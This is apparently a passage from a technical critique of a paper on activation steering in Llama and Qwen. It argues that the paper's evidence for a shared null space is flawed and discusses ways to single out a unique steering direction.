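The algebra is right, but it applies only where the Jacobian has a nonzero null space, and the Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose the logits depend on the first two entries of the activation for one prompt and on the last two for another. Each prompt has a null direction, but no direction is null for both. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that different prompts share most of their null space, but they do not measure the overlap. At the last layer, the diversity condition rules out null directions, because the differences between output vectors then span the whole space and every change to the activation alters some probability.

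Venkatesh and Kurapath's evidence for a large null space comes from a different matrix, the covariance of activations across 200 prompts. They counted its singular values above 0.01, finding 57 to 63 for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen, and treated all other dimensions as having no effect on the output. But the covariance only measures how much activations vary across prompts, and changing them along a direction where they hardly vary can still affect the output. With one activation per prompt, the covariance matrix has a rank of at most 199, so this method would count at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as inert even if all of them affected the output. (The paper reports inert shares of 94% and 86%, which are consistent with dividing by 1,000. Dividing by the models' actual dimensions gives 99% and 93%.) Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified that the two matrices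 have the same null space.

A direction that affects the output only weakly may still carry a factor, so dismissing weak directions could discard the factors one is looking for. At the last layer, moving along a direction in which the output vectors vary little changes the logits only slightly. Acharya and colleagues found that concepts lie disproportionately in such directions. They ordered directions from the most to the least variance in the output vectors. On average, half of a concept's squared length lay beyond the directions that account for the first 93% of the variance. For random directions, the halfway point came at 76% of the variance.

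A simpler problem with the main experiment is that the random vector has length 1, while v is an unscaled difference in means whose length the paper does not report. If v has length 10, adding the random vector turns it by less than 6 degrees and lengthens it by 0.5%. v and the sum would then have similar effects even if the model had no null space.

In an appendix that compares vectors of equal length, adding an orthogonal vector as long as v moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as v itself did. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that this change is smaller than the one from replacing v with a random vector of the same length, by a factor of 0.47 to 0.73. Geometry alone would produce such ratios, because replacing v removes one vector and adds another, which is a move √2 times as long. If all directions had equal effects, the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71, and Qwen's five ratios are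 between 0.67 and 0.73.

Llama's ratios are lower because v has a stronger effect than a random vector. For formality, v moved the logits by 119 and the orthogonal vector moved them by 64. Treating these as the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle predicts a distance of 135 for the replacement. The measured distance was 137, so a null space isn't needed to explain these figures.

The classifier scores are also too noisy to prove equivalence. For two independent sets of 100 scores, Cohen's d has a standard error of about 0.14, so even identical steering vectors would produce an average absolute d of about 0.11. The reported averages are close to this, so they are compatible with no difference. But a single estimate of 0.12 is also compatible with a true value of 0.4. To show equivalence, the whole confidence interval would have to lie within the negligible range.

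In a separate test with changed topics and genres, Cohen's d for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits. But higher variance would make Cohen's d smaller for a given difference in averages, because Cohen's d divides that difference by the standard deviation.

Interpreting the result for nearly opposite vectors requires knowing how much v changes the scores compared with no steering. The paper plots scores at several steering strengths but gives no effect size for this comparison. If v had little effect, almost any two vectors would look equivalent. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, and the paper describes no rule for choosing it. With the opposite sign, the cosine would have been +0.54.

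### What would single out one direction?

A version of this conclusion holds even without a null space. Suppose an experiment measures behaviour with one score, such as how often the model writes a summary. To first order, adding a vector v to the activations changes the average score by w·v, where w is the average gradient of the score with respect to the activations. Adding any vector perpendicular to w doesn't change the result to first order, so in a 4,096-dimensional activation space, one measurement leaves 4,095 dimensions undetermined.

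In the running example without an interaction, suppose the goal probe (1, −1/3) gives the score. Adding the goal difference (2, 0) raises the score by 2, and so does adding (3, 3). But (3, 3) is the sum of the goal and framing differences, so adding it turns a translation in a story into a plain summary, which changes the framing as well as the goal. A test that counts only summaries therefore cannot distinguish the two vectors.

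Choosing the shortest vector that works does not solve the problem. In this example, that vector is (1.8, −0.6), which also moves a plain request a fifth of the way towards a story. Changing the coordinates would also change which vector is shortest.

In this example, measuring the framing as well is enough to identify the direction. The framing score h₂/3 stays the same after adding (2, 0) but rises by 1 after adding (3, 3). Only (2, 0) changes the goal by 2 and leaves the framing unchanged. Park and colleagues prove a general version for the last layer. If the output directions of d concepts are linearly independent, the steering direction that changes one concept and leaves the other d − 1 separable concepts unchanged is unique up to its length. For Llama 3, this would require 4,095 other concepts, and nobody has such a list. Still, each additional factor an experiment measures rules out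 some of the wrong candidates.

Testing on several kinds of prompts rules out other candidate directions. Two vectors may have the same effect on business emails but different effects on poems, because the Jacobian changes with the prompt. This works only if the experiment scores each kind of prompt separately, since averaging the scores produces a single measurement again. The ambiguity remains only for directions that have no effect on any of the prompts, although Venkatesh and Kurapath make the broader claim that more varied prompts would not remove it.

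Sparsity is a third constraint. As with sparse shift autoencoders, it can rule out mixtures of the factors only if the data contain suitable changes. Venkatesh and Kurapath name it as a possible constraint but did not test whether it recovers a unique vector.

One can also choose the edit with the fewest side effects. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) derive a geometry from the model's output probabilities and use it for a method called dual steering. They prove that it changes the target concept while minimising the change to other concepts. The method therefore chooses an edit by its effect on behaviour instead of arbitrarily preferring a short vector, but it starts from a linear probe for the target concept. If the probe's training data confounded goal with framing, dual steering would steer a mixture of the two.
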